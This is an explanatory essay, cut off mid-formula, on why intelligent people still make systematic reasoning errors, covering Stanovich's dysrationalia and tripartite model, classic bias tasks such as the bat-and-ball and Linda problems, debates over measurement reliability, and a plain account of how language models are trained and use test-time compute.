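# Causes of the human gap between intelligence and rationality, and which of them apply to AI

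## Intelligence, rationality and the size of the gap between them

Cognitive psychologists distinguish between intelligence and rationality, though people often don't in everyday speech. Intelligence is what cognitive ability tests measure, such as the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles or hold several items in mind while working on them. Rationality means holding beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. The two are correlated to some degree, but people with high test scores still misjudge probabilities, overlook relevant statistics and cling to beliefs despite evidence against them. Many of these errors are systematic, meaning that different people err in the same direction on the same problem.

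Psychologists disagree about what causes the gap between intelligence and rationality. The main proposed explanations are that people save mental effort, have poor habits in using their ability, lack knowledge or hold false beliefs, have minds that evolved for different surroundings, and want to reach a particular conclusion. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, now do well on demanding tests of ability, which raises the questions of whether that ability brings good judgment and, where it doesn't, whether the causes are the same as in humans.

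### What the two words cover

"Intelligence" here has a narrow meaning, the abilities that existing IQ tests measure. Makay (2019), in *Book Review*, attributes this usage to the psychologist Keith Stanovich. More than a century ago, Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common element general intelligence, or g (Stanovich and West, 2014, *What intelligence tests miss*). Two abilities closely tied to g are fluid intelligence, which is reasoning through novel problems, and working memory capacity, which is how much a person can keep available while thinking. It is also reasonable to count sound judgment as part of intelligence, but doing so closes the gap by definition. Under the narrow meaning, how closely intelligence and rationality are related is an open, empirical question.

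Rationality concerns both beliefs (epistemic rationality) and actions (instrumental rationality). A gambler who thinks that a run of losses makes a win due is epistemically irrational, while one who knows the odds and wants above all to keep the house but bets it anyway is instrumentally irrational. In Progress Focused's *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2009), Stanovich complains about critics who reduce rationality to skill at the syllogisms taught in an introductory philosophy course, when cognitive scientists use the term much more broadly.

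### Two problems with a tempting wrong answer

Most research on the gap relies on heuristics-and-biases tasks, which are problems where most people predictably violate the rules of logic, probability theory or consistent choice. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman started this line of work in the early 1970s. They used "heuristic" to mean a mental shortcut and "bias" to mean the systematic error it can produce.

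The bat-and-ball problem comes from Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (2005). A bat and a ball sell for $1.10 as a pair, with the bat priced at $1.00 more than the ball, and the solver has to work out the ball's price. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs x, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* that this takes little computation. Psychologists therefore treat the problem as a measure of whether people stop to think, as well as whether they can work out the answer.

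Dual-process theory is the usual explanation of what goes wrong. It distinguishes Type 1 processing, which is fast and automatic, from Type 2 processing, which is slow and effortful. For Evans and Stanovich (2013), the defining difference is that Type 2 processing supports hypothetical thinking and relies heavily on working memory. In their account, Type 1 processes produce a default response, such as "ten cents" in the bat-and-ball problem, which stands unless Type 2 reasoning intervenes. Type 1 responses can also be correct. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Thompson and colleagues in which people of higher cognitive ability were more often right in their first, intuitive response, perhaps because practice had made the correct method automatic.

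The Linda problem tests a basic rule of probability. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear protests. Participants are asked whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. The second statement cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yet 80 to 90 percent of Tversky and Kahneman's participants chose it, according to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021). Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge by resemblance, and a feminist bank teller sounds more like Linda. The format of the question also matters. In a later experiment, the share of errors fell from 78 to 42 percent when participants estimated probabilities as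 numbers instead of ranking the statements.

Items on fluid intelligence tests can be very hard, but they seldom include a lure of this sort. That difference alone is a reason to expect some people to do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

### Dysrationalia

In *Dysrationalia*, Stanovich (1993) named the gap "dysrationalia" by analogy with learning disabilities. On the traditional definition, a child of normal intelligence has a reading disability if they read worse than their IQ score would predict. Stanovich argued that if reading badly despite adequate intelligence is a disability, then thinking and acting irrationally despite adequate intelligence should be one too. He made the proposal partly to get researchers to look harder at the role of intelligence in their definitions of learning disabilities.

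One of the original examples was a survey of Canadian members of Mensa, a club that admits people on IQ scores alone. Of those who answered, 44 percent believed in astrology, 51 percent in biorhythms and 56 percent in visitors from other planets. Robert Sternberg, a psychologist of intelligence, replied that nobody had conclusively disproved any of these beliefs, so holding them did not prove irrationality. He was more worried that "dysrational" could become a label for people whose beliefs the labeler rejects. Stanovich answered that whether someone is dysrational depends on how well they weigh the arguments and evidence for and against a belief, not on what the belief is. He added that the concept of intelligence can also be misused, yet Sternberg used it freely.

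The reply seems right in principle, but it counts against the Mensa example. A survey of beliefs doesn't show how people came to hold them. Someone can reach a false belief by reasoning carefully from bad information, or a true one by luck. Heuristics-and-biases tasks avoid much of this problem because everyone sees the same evidence and the correct answer usually doesn't depend on the examiner's opinions.

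### How strongly the two go together

Burgoyne and colleagues gave a long series of tests to 331 people aged 18 to 35, recruited from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the city of Atlanta. Three tests measured fluid intelligence and three measured working memory capacity. Four measured attention control, the ability to keep thought and action on a goal when an automatic response conflicts with it. In one of these four, a star flashes on one side of the screen and the participant must look to the opposite side to see a letter that appears there briefly.

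Four more tasks measured rationality. One had seven problems like the Linda problem. Another was the Wason selection task, in which participants see cards marked A, D, 4 and 7 and must choose two to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. The right cards are A and 7, since only these could break the rule, but people often pick the 4. The other two tasks tested whether people neglect base rates, the background frequencies that should inform a judgment. In the first, participants learned that a sample held, say, 996 women and 4 men, read a description of one person in it that fitted a stereotype of men, and judged whether that person was a man or a woman. In the second, they worked out, for instance, how likely someone who tests positive is to have a disease. On average, people solved only 2.3 of the seven Linda-type problems and fewer than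 one of the ten selection problems.

The team then compared latent variables, which researchers estimate from what several tests have in common. A score on any single test also reflects luck and the quirks of that test, which a whole set of tests shouldn't share, so a correlation between latent variables is in theory free of measurement error. Rationality correlated .54 with general intelligence, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. It correlated .56 with fluid intelligence, .44 with working memory capacity and .49 with attention control. Once the team allowed for attention control, the link with working memory fell to a statistically insignificant .10 and the link with fluid intelligence fell to .32. Holding back the first response seems to be a good part of what the two kinds of test share.

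A correlation of .54 means that intelligence and rationality share 29 percent of their variance. If both follow a bell curve, about one in four people who are one standard deviation above average in intelligence (an IQ of about 115) would be below average in rationality, so dysrationalia would not be rare.

It is unclear how much this figure shows about rationality in general, because it depends on which tasks make up the rationality factor. On the medical-test type of base-rate problem, people who did better on the other tasks gave answers further from the correct one. Burgoyne and colleagues reasonably left that task out, since the factor would have been impossible to interpret with it, but the analysis therefore includes only tasks whose scores rose together. The factor also accounts for 74 percent of the variance in the Linda-type problems and only 11 percent in the selection task, so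 "rationality" here mostly means skill with probability.

Earlier results look weaker at first sight. In two experiments published in 1998, Stanovich and Richard West correlated university students' scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, with one bias task at a time. The strongest correlation, .47, was with judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion is unbelievable. The weakest, .17, was with outcome bias, the habit of rating a decision by how it turned out. Overconfidence had a negligible relation to ability. Stanovich writes in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* that errors like the one in the Linda problem are at best slightly related to intelligence.

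Part of the difference is arithmetic. Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in test scores that is not noise, and noise weakens correlations in a known way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

In the Atlanta data, the Linda-type problems correlated .39 with Raven's matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence. The reliabilities were .69 and .81, and dividing .39 by the square root of their product to correct for measurement error gives .52. The same correction raises the correlation for the stereotype version of the base-rate task from .33 to .54. A true correlation of about .5 would therefore look modest when measured with a single task and noisy tests. Adding tasks together also averages out noise, and when Stanovich and West summed seven of theirs, the total correlated .55 with SAT scores. The selection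 task's correlation rises only from .19 to .26, but its scores also bunched near zero, which the formula does not correct for.

The highest figure comes from Stanovich's own work. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak built the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a battery of 20 subtests, and its total score correlated .695 with a short test of vocabulary and analogies. That would make the gap much smaller. But Makay observes that the battery omits myside bias, the tendency to evaluate evidence in favor of one's own prior opinion, which Stanovich and West had found to be unrelated to cognitive ability. A battery that included it might well show a wider gap.

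### The case against the measurements

Skeptics doubt that such scores measure one thing, or measure it well. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, wrote two versions of a 13-task survey that differed only in wording and collected 1,279 responses. Within each version, the tasks were only weakly related, and the two versions produced different patterns of underlying factors. A second study, which used three established problems for each of seven biases, had similar results. Two problems that supposedly test the same bias are apparently not interchangeable. Some scoring is also crude. One test for the gambler's fallacy asks about a woman who has just won three times on a slot machine. It counts any wrong estimate of her next chance as the fallacy, even an estimate that her chances have gone up, which is the opposite mistake.

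Even the answer scored as correct can be open to argument. One of Burgoyne and colleagues' own items describes Kurt, who works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits, and asks whether he lives in a condo or a farmhouse, given a sample in which farmhouses vastly outnumber condos. If a participant thinks the description is 300 times likelier to fit a condo dweller, that almost cancels the base rate of about 1 in 332. The "biased" answer, condo, is then about as good as the official answer, farmhouse.

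Bruckmaier and colleagues analyzed the most famous problems as a set, using answers from 2,643 pupils aged 16 to 18 in Luxembourg. The set's internal consistency was .21, while researchers usually want at least .70. For the problems in their traditional wording, internal consistency was about zero, and correlations with intelligence ran from −.02 to .05. The design left little room for higher values, because there was only one item per problem, between 2 and 16 percent of pupils solved each traditional item, and the intelligence scale had a consistency of only .43. On versions with easier wording or a familiar setting, the correlations with intelligence rose to between .09 and .13, and those with mathematical skill to between .21 and .33.

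Some measures of bias are reliable. *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* (Berthet and de Gardelle, 2023) reviewed 108 studies covering 41 biases. Of the 78 studies that used several items per task, only 14 reported reliability. Reported reliability was mostly above .70, but repeatedly low for framing effects (choosing differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses) and the sunk cost fallacy (persisting because of what one has already spent). Publication bias may have inflated these figures.

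Results from reliable tasks are a harder problem for Stanovich's view. Stankov (2017), in *Overemphasized "g"*, reports a study of seven biases in which the average correlation between one bias and another was .06. The biases formed at least two factors, which correlated only .17 on average with fluid intelligence and acquired knowledge. The measures had satisfactory reliability, so noise cannot explain these low correlations. The skeptics' two complaints have different implications for the gap. If the tasks are merely noisy, the true link with intelligence is stronger than it looks and the gap is narrower. If they are reliable and still unrelated, the gap is real but rationality is not a single ability. The evidence best fits a mixture of the two, because performance on probability and logic problems correlates with intelligence at around .5 after correction, while several other biases barely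 correlate with it.

If the skeptics are right, dysrationalia is not one condition and there is no single measure of how rational a person is, but people still make the errors. Reliability concerns how consistently a test ranks people, and a problem that nearly everyone fails can rank almost nobody, even though it shows the error very clearly. In the Atlanta sample, participants got 6 percent of the abstract selection problems right. Random lapses of attention would scatter the wrong answers, but people converge on the same ones, such as ten cents, the card with the 4 and the feminist bank teller. Researchers still need to explain why people converge on these answers and why ability does not do more to prevent it, and the explanation may differ from task to task.

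### How a language model is made and used

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, developers run it on enormous amounts of text from web pages, books and computer code, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody programs in the rules of grammar or probability theory. The network learns them to the extent that they help it predict text, and it learns common mistakes and false beliefs to the extent that they help too. The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant, so developers train it further, in a stage called post-training. They first train it on example answers, then usually apply reinforcement learning,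 in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure assigns each a reward, and an algorithm makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The reward may come from human ratings, from a second model that predicts such ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. The model generates one token, adds it to the text so far and repeats the computation for the next. An early chatbot typically began its answer at once, so if its first figure for the bat-and-ball problem was ten cents, it had written no working that could have led to a better one. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Everything it writes becomes input for later tokens, so it can set down the equation, try ten cents, calculate a total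 of $1.20 instead of $1.10 and start again. The computation a model uses while answering is called test-time compute, and researchers often measure it in tokens. Using more takes longer and costs more money, and developers commonly let users set how much a model may use on a question.

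## The cognitive miser, the three-part mind and thinking dispositions

According to Stanovich, intelligence does so little to prevent these errors partly because the problems that elicit them don't signal that they need careful thought. The instructions and items on an intelligence test make this obvious, so anyone taking one can tell that the first answer to come to mind probably isn't good enough. The bat-and-ball problem gives no such cue, and Stanovich argues in *Overcoming Miserly Processing* (2020) that people have to notice for themselves that they need to think.

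Often they don't notice, which Stanovich attributes to cognitive miserliness, the tendency to use the least demanding mental process available even when more thought would help. More powerful ways of thinking are slow, take up attention and can feel unpleasant. Other researchers defend this tendency as the best use of limited computation, but Stanovich considers it one of the main causes of dysrationalia. He argues that intelligence gives little protection against miserliness. In Scientific American, he put the correlation between IQ and avoiding miserly thinking at only .20 to .30, and noted that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard had failed the bat-and-ball problem and others like it.

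### Three levels of control

Stanovich divides effortful thinking, which dual-process theory usually treats as one thing, into two parts. Together with the automatic part, these form the tripartite model of the mind, which Evans and Stanovich (2013) set out in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*.

The autonomous mind is the source of Type 1 processing, which runs by itself without using working memory. It includes inborn reactions, habits, and skills practiced until they need no attention, such as reading. The algorithmic mind is the capacity for Type 2 processing, which lets a person hold back a response, keep several things in mind, and follow a supposition through to its consequences. The reflective mind consists of a person's goals and their standards for forming beliefs and making decisions, which affect whether they start thinking hard and how soon they stop. The three "minds"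 are levels of control within one mind. A response from the autonomous level goes ahead unless the algorithmic level suppresses it, which it does only when the reflective level triggers the suppression.

Intelligence tests measure the algorithmic mind. The examiner tells people what to aim at and that it will take effort, so the scores mostly reflect how well they can sustain the thinking. Thinking dispositions belong to the reflective mind and are stable tendencies in how people use their ability, such as how much information they gather before reaching a conclusion, whether they look for other points of view, and how closely the strength of their opinions follows the evidence. Evans and Stanovich see few continuous differences between people in the autonomous mind. On this model, a dysrational person may have an excellent algorithmic mind but seldom use it unless somebody tells them to.

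Attention control accounted for a good part of the link between intelligence and rationality in the Atlanta data. In *Rationality and the Reflective Mind* (2011), Stanovich assigns measures of attention control to the algorithmic mind. In the flashing-star test, the experimenter tells participants to look the other way, so they already know that the automatic response is wrong. The test measures whether they can hold it back. In the bat-and-ball problem, participants first have to find out that their automatic response is wrong.

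### The steps from ten cents to five

"Ten cents" comes from the autonomous mind. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes Kahneman and Frederick's suggestion that it comes to mind because $1.10 divides naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and 10 cents is about the right size for the answer.

To correct this answer, a person first has to detect that it may be wrong. The easiest way is to check the total, which comes to $1.20 instead of $1.10. Stanovich thinks most errors occur because people don't check, even though they know enough arithmetic to see the mistake. He considers this the shallowest kind of miserliness, because Type 2 processing plays no real part in it.

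Someone who suspects a mistake then has to override the first answer, which means holding it back while they look for a better one. This can fail too, because they may do the check or feel uneasy but think of no alternative, and write down ten cents because it still looks right. Stanovich reserves the term "override failure" for cases like this, in which Type 2 processing starts but doesn't replace the first answer. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould described this kind of struggle with the Linda problem. He knew that the feminist bank teller could not be the more probable option, yet a voice in his head kept shouting that Linda couldn't be a bank teller. Most people who get the problem wrong feel no such struggle, so Stanovich classes their error as a failure of detection. Many failures of willpower, however, are override failures, because the person knows what they ought to do.

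After overriding an intuitive answer, a person has to find another by reasoning about a price that they don't yet believe in. They might suppose that the ball costs five cents, work out that the bat then costs $1.05 and see that the total is right, or they might call the price x and solve the equation. Either way they must keep the supposition separate from what they believe, which Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) argues that people need decoupling both to hold back an intuitive answer and to simulate an alternative. Fluid intelligence tests measure the ability to sustain decoupling, while the tendency to start it is a disposition. Errors at this stage are slips, such as losing track of which price was the supposed one. The bat-and-ball problem is too easy to cause many of them, but a puzzle with six unknowns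 would defeat most people at this stage, however willing they were to think.

All these steps depend on knowledge. A person who doesn't grasp what "$1.00 more than the ball" implies can neither notice that ten cents fails nor calculate the right price. Stanovich uses "mindware" for the learned rules, strategies and beliefs that a person can bring to a problem, and he describes a continuum in how well someone has learned the rule they need:

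| How well the person has learned the rule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Not at all | The intuitive answer meets no opposition, and the error is due to a mindware gap |
| Weakly | The person could work out the right answer but doesn't see the need |
| Better | The person notices a conflict, but the intuitive answer usually wins |
| Well | The person notices the conflict and usually overrides the intuition |
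| Until it is automatic | The right answer comes to mind first, with nothing to override |

Any of the errors in the first three rows could lead someone to answer "ten cents," so the answer gives little indication of which error occurred. A remedy for one may do nothing for another. For instance, telling people to slow down should help those who know the rule but don't check their answer, and do little for those who never learned it.

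### Thinking hard about only one possibility

Miserly thinking isn't always quick. In Scientific American, Stanovich gives an example from the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne. Anne is looking at George, who is unmarried. Is any married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is looking at her. More than 80 percent of people say there is no way to tell, since the problem leaves out whether Anne is married.

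Someone can get this wrong after real effort. They consider Jack and Anne, then Anne and George, and find each time that the answer depends on Anne. Both steps are sound, and together they seem to show that the question has no answer. But they haven't kept the description as given and supposed first that Anne is married, then that she is unmarried. Stanovich calls this way of thinking "serial associative cognition with focal bias." It is serial because it goes one step at a time, associative because each thought just prompts the next, and focally biased because it stays with the person's initial model of the situation. It is the kind of Type 2 processing that takes the least mental effort.

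Most people solve Levesque's problem if somebody tells them to consider every possibility or removes the option "there is no way to tell". So they have the ability but lack the inclination to use it unprompted. The wrong answer alone doesn't prove focal bias, though, because a person who glanced at the problem and guessed would give the same answer.

The category matters to the theory because it means that effort does not guarantee rationality. A person can spend weeks comparing two job offers without considering whether to stay where they are, and spending more time on the comparison would not help them.

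### When ability helps

If the usual obstacle is noticing the need for thought, ability should matter most when something else has alerted people to that need. Studies of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, fit this well. In pooled results from three early experiments, reported by Evans and Stanovich, 71 percent of participants accepted an invalid argument whose conclusion was true (some addictive things are not cigarettes), while only 56 percent accepted a valid one whose conclusion sounded false (some vitamin tablets are not nutritional). In a 2010 study by Evans and others, higher ability helped people suppress this bias only when the instructions specifically told them to reason logically.

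In some experiments, participants can't spot an inconsistency in their own answers because each of them sees only one version of a problem. In this between-subjects design, one group might read about a medical program in terms of lives saved and another in terms of lives lost, and the bias shows up only as a difference between the groups. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many classic biases, including framing and conjunction effects, had no correlation with cognitive ability. This is about what the theory predicts, since skill at overriding a response doesn't help someone who has no reason to doubt it.

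Ability also matters little when people can solve a problem by intuition. In some realistic versions of the Wason selection task, familiar cues lead people to the right cards with little effort, and the correlation between ability and performance largely disappears.

Other experiments interfere with Type 2 processing directly. When participants have to answer quickly or keep something else in memory, they become less accurate at logic and more prone to belief bias. On the Linda problem, a memory load sharply reduces correct answers. People move toward the intuitive answer rather than guessing at random, which suggests that the intuition was already present and that they had been using effort to suppress it.

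### Actively open-minded thinking

The theory needs a way to measure dispositions separately from ability. The best-known disposition is actively open-minded thinking, a concept from the psychologist Jonathan Baron. It is the willingness to consider other opinions, take account of evidence against one's own views, put off a conclusion, and reflect before deciding. Stanovich's group has worked on a questionnaire to measure it for more than 25 years, and Stanovich and Toplak now recommend a version with 13 statements. Respondents rate each statement on a six-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Agreeing with some statements raises the score, such as "People should always take into consideration evidence that goes against their opinions." Disagreeing with others raises it, such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" and "Intuition is the best guide in making decisions."

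People who score higher on the thinking-disposition scale do better on a wide range of bias tasks, including base-rate problems, the selection task, the gambler's fallacy and framing. An earlier 30-item version of the scale correlated with all 20 subtests of the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, and it still predicted performance on 17 of them after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. This is the main evidence that dispositions contribute to performance independently of cognitive ability.

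Ability tests contain noise, so controlling for their scores doesn't remove all of the effect of ability. Suppose that true ability correlates .5 with a bias task and .3 with open-mindedness, that open-mindedness has no effect on the task, and that the ability test has a reliability of .7. After the correction, open-mindedness would still appear to correlate about .05 with the task, a small correlation that could be statistically significant in a large sample. The size of the remaining correlations therefore matters more than the count of 17 subtests.

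Open-mindedness also goes with fewer superstitious and conspiratorial beliefs. Stanovich and Toplak give these correlations from their own group's work, where the online samples come from two services that pay volunteers to take part in studies:

| Sample | Superstition | Conspiracy belief |
|---|---|---|
| University students | −.44 | −.34 and −.26 |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | −.59 | −.48 |
| Prolific | −.39 to −.53 | −.19 to −.29 |

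Results depend a good deal on the questionnaire. Another team used a different scale of open-mindedness and a different inventory of conspiracy theories, and found a correlation of only −.07.

Agreement with a few rather bland statements predicts whether someone solves the Linda problem, and Stanovich and Toplak think this is because agreement reflects a tendency to start decoupling. Someone who distrusts quick decisions is more likely to question a first answer, and someone who thinks people should revise their conclusions is used to setting an opinion aside while trying out another. Stanovich and Toplak don't claim that more open-mindedness is always better. A person can reflect too much as well as too little, so their battery includes open-mindedness as a supplementary scale and not as a component of rationality.

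The questionnaire may measure how people like to see themselves, since it is easy to agree that one should consider new information. Stanovich and Toplak found a version of this problem in their own items, several of which asked whether people should revise their "beliefs" in light of evidence. A secular respondent could say yes while thinking of something trivial, such as which supermarket has the better deli counter, while a religious respondent was more likely to think of their faith. When another team replaced "belief" with "opinion," the correlation between open-mindedness and religious belief shrank from −.42 to −.20, so the answers partly depended on what respondents had in mind. Stanovich and Toplak admit that they missed the bias for years, perhaps because everyone who wrote the items was secular.

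Self-image explains some of the findings better than others. Superstition and conspiracy belief are also measured by questionnaire, so people who want to appear reasonable can score well on both the scale and those measures. Bias tasks are harder to fake, because wanting to look open-minded doesn't help anyone work out which cards to turn over in the Wason selection task. People's answers on the scale must therefore reflect something about good thinking, though this may be knowledge of what good thinking is supposed to look like as much as a habit of doing it. Baron takes the scale to measure which standards people endorse, and thinks they may not apply those standards when they are strongly committed to a view. That would help to explain why the scale fails to predict myside bias.

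A test of behavior avoids some of these problems. Toplak, West and Stanovich found in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks* that the short test containing the bat-and-ball problem predicted performance on other bias tasks well beyond what intelligence and executive function could explain. They think this is because the test measures miserly thinking directly instead of relying on people's descriptions of themselves. But the score still depends partly on arithmetic skill.

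### Confidence and the threshold for answering

Jackson, Kleitman and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive Abilities, Monitoring Confidence, and Control Thresholds Explain Individual Differences in Heuristics*, tried to break detection into parts they could measure by behavior. In their model, confidence in an answer builds as a person considers it, and the person responds once it reaches a threshold. "Ten cents" comes to mind so easily that confidence in it rises fast. Someone with a low threshold, or who tends to feel confident about everything, gives that answer at once. Someone with a higher threshold or less confidence has time for Type 2 processing to begin. Confidence in ten cents then falls, and confidence in five cents rises until it reaches the threshold.

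They tested 250 first-year psychology students in Sydney. Three reasoning tests, including Raven's matrices, measured fluid ability. Students also rated how confident they were in their answers on these tests, and the average rating served as the measure of confidence. To measure thresholds, the team had students diagnose patients with a fictional virus from pairs of symptoms. After each diagnosis, students rated their confidence and chose either to treat the patient or to order a blood test. A student's threshold was the confidence level at which they switched from testing to treating, which averaged about 53 percent. A similar exercise with investments gave a second estimate of the threshold.

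Together, the three variables accounted for all the variance that the bias tasks shared. Once the team controlled for them, no two tasks correlated significantly. Students with higher fluid ability did better on all four tasks that have correct or consistent answers. At equal ability, less confident students did better on three of the four. A higher threshold predicted better performance only on the Cognitive Reflection Test, and was also associated with choosing fewer risky gambles.

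The result is less sweeping than it sounds, because the tasks had little in common. The team dropped two of its seven tasks as too unreliable, which left five tasks and ten pairs. Only one pair had a correlation above .25. The Cognitive Reflection Test correlated at .43 with an exercise in choosing DVD players according to a buyer's rules, and both take a fair amount of working out. The model explained 56 and 44 percent of the variance in these two tasks, but no more than 7 percent in any of the others. Jackson and colleagues mainly explained why students who do well on one demanding task do well on another.

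Confident students were usually abler, and in the raw data they did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Confidence was a disadvantage only when students of equal ability were compared. Since confidence and ability were scored on the same reasoning tests, this means that overconfident people make more errors of this kind. That is plausible and fits Stanovich's account, in which such people have less reason to check their answers. The correlation of .49 between the Cognitive Reflection Test and Raven's matrices fits his account less well, because it is well above his estimate of .20 to .30 for miserliness and IQ. Part of the correlation must come from the arithmetic in the test, but it is hard to maintain that intelligent people are just as miserly as everyone else.

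The evidence mostly suggests that a high threshold is a disposition rather than an ability. Thresholds had a weak and statistically insignificant relation to fluid ability (−.19), and students were somewhat consistent, with their thresholds for medicine and investment correlating .40. A high threshold helps with problems that contain a lure, but an experienced firefighter with reliable intuitions would lose time by demanding near certainty. Jackson and colleagues therefore describe it as a strategy that suits some situations. They also doubt that people differ in any general ability to detect errors, although they didn't test this directly.

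Choosing the right threshold for the situation might still be an ability. People adjust their thresholds as the stakes change, and some may do it better than others. Wrong diagnoses in the experiment killed imaginary patients, while wrong answers to the bias tasks had no consequences, so a student could sensibly have been careful with the diagnoses and casual with the bias tasks. This may be why thresholds predicted so little. It also suggests that psychologists should study how well people match their caution to the stakes, as well as how cautious they are on average.

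### Able people with good intuitions

A more basic doubt is whether Stanovich is right that, in these errors, a wrong intuition comes first and reflection then corrects it. If that were the whole explanation, intelligent people would do better because they are better at correcting their intuitions. Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018), in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?*, tested this by asking people to ignore logic.

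In their first experiment, 112 students judged 64 short arguments, such as one that goes from "all cars are blurbs" and "all blurbs are cheap" to "all cars are cheap." When the screen showed LOGIC, they said whether the conclusion followed, which it does in this example. When it showed BELIEF, they said whether the conclusion was believable, which it isn't. On the standard view, belief comes automatically to everyone, so it should interfere with judgments about logic, especially in less able people, and judgments about belief should be easy for everybody. The second experiment tested the same idea on 224 people using base-rate problems, with instructions to answer according to either the statistics or the stereotype. Half of the people had a strict deadline.

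When logic and belief conflicted, less able participants did better at judging by belief, as expected. More able participants did better at judging by logic or statistics, and had trouble ignoring the numbers even when instructed to. The deadline should have left little time for Type 2 processing, but it did not change this pattern. Thompson and colleagues conclude that at least part of the link between ability and good reasoning may come from intuition. An earlier study by Thompson and a colleague is consistent with this. Participants gave a quick first answer and then a considered one, and IQ correlated with accuracy on both.

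These results fit poorly with the tripartite model, which places the important differences between people in the algorithmic and reflective minds and few in the autonomous mind. Work by the psychologist Wim De Neys raises a related difficulty, because people who give the biased answer often show signs of having noticed a conflict, such as a slower response or lower confidence. Burič (2023), in *Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility*, found some of these signs in 196 Slovak adults. On average they solved 3.5 of four syllogisms when logic and belief agreed, but only 0.9 of four when the two conflicted. They were about one point less confident on the conflicting syllogisms, on an eleven-point scale, but took no longer over them. On base-rate problems, conflict made them both slightly slower and slightly less confident. Many people seem to notice that something is wrong, but too faintly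 to act on it.

De Neys and Bago explain this by proposing that a problem can trigger two intuitions at once, one from the lure and one from learned logic. The person's first answer depends on which is stronger. The person may still reflect afterward, but doesn't need to in order to answer correctly.

Stanovich's reply is that abler people's correct intuitions come from earlier learning, which is the last row of his continuum. He and Evans had already rejected the idea that Type 1 processing always causes the bias and Type 2 always corrects it. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. A slow correct answer can count as a successful override and a fast one as the use of an automatic rule, so researchers need an independent way to tell how automatic a rule has become.

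Burič tried to provide one. Participants solved problems without any lure, such as plain syllogisms, within a few seconds and while remembering a pattern of dots. Those who got these right presumably knew the rule well enough to apply it automatically. According to Stanovich's model, they should also have been the best at detecting conflict, but they were on only one of the measures. How automatic the rule was predicted accuracy on the problems with a lure, but not once other variables were included in the analysis. Burič concludes that the model gets little support, but adds that if a rule is fully automatic, the wrong answer may never tempt the person, leaving no conflict to detect.

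Whether intuition gives the correct answer may depend on how hard the problem is. Thompson and colleagues cite research in which the validity of very simple arguments interfered with judgments of belief more than beliefs interfered with judgments of validity. The reverse was true for the most difficult arguments. Correct intuitions are therefore most likely when the logic is simple and familiar. The bat-and-ball problem is simple enough that someone used to such sums may see "five cents" straight away. With long chains of reasoning or unfamiliar rules, people are unlikely to have the right answer ready, and Stanovich's sequence of detection, override and simulation better describes what they need to do.

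## Saving effort as the best use of limited computation

Stanovich regards the habit of saving mental effort as a fault, but a rival school considers it sensible, because thinking takes time and attention that people need for other things. On this view, we should expect many human biases in anyone who makes the best possible use of limited computation.

### From "good enough" to a formula

In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued that a rational strategy has to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind, an idea known as bounded rationality. One such strategy is satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. If every payoff of the second gamble they check is between $5.50 and $9.75, they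 can take it and save the effort of checking the other five, even though one of those might be better.

Simon's idea leaves open how much effort is enough. Computer scientists needed an exact answer, since a chess program that searches too long loses on the clock. In 1991 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action with its own costs and benefits, an approach known as metareasoning:

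value of computation = expected utility of the action chosen after computing − expected utility of the action one would choose now − cost of computing

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the decision-maker's own standards. More computation is worthwhile only while the expected gain in utility from a better decision outweighs the time and effort it takes, so a computation that could not change the decision is never worthwhile.

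Russell later extended the idea from single computations to whole programs. A program is "bounded-optimal" if no other program that the same machine could run would do better. Perfect rationality may be out of reach for a given machine, but one of its possible programs must be the best. Lieder (2020) built on this work to redefine human rationality as thinking in ways that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. This is resource rationality, which Lieder and Griffiths express in a formula that, slightly simplified, reads:

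h* = argmax over h in H of { E[u(result) | h] − E[cost | h] }

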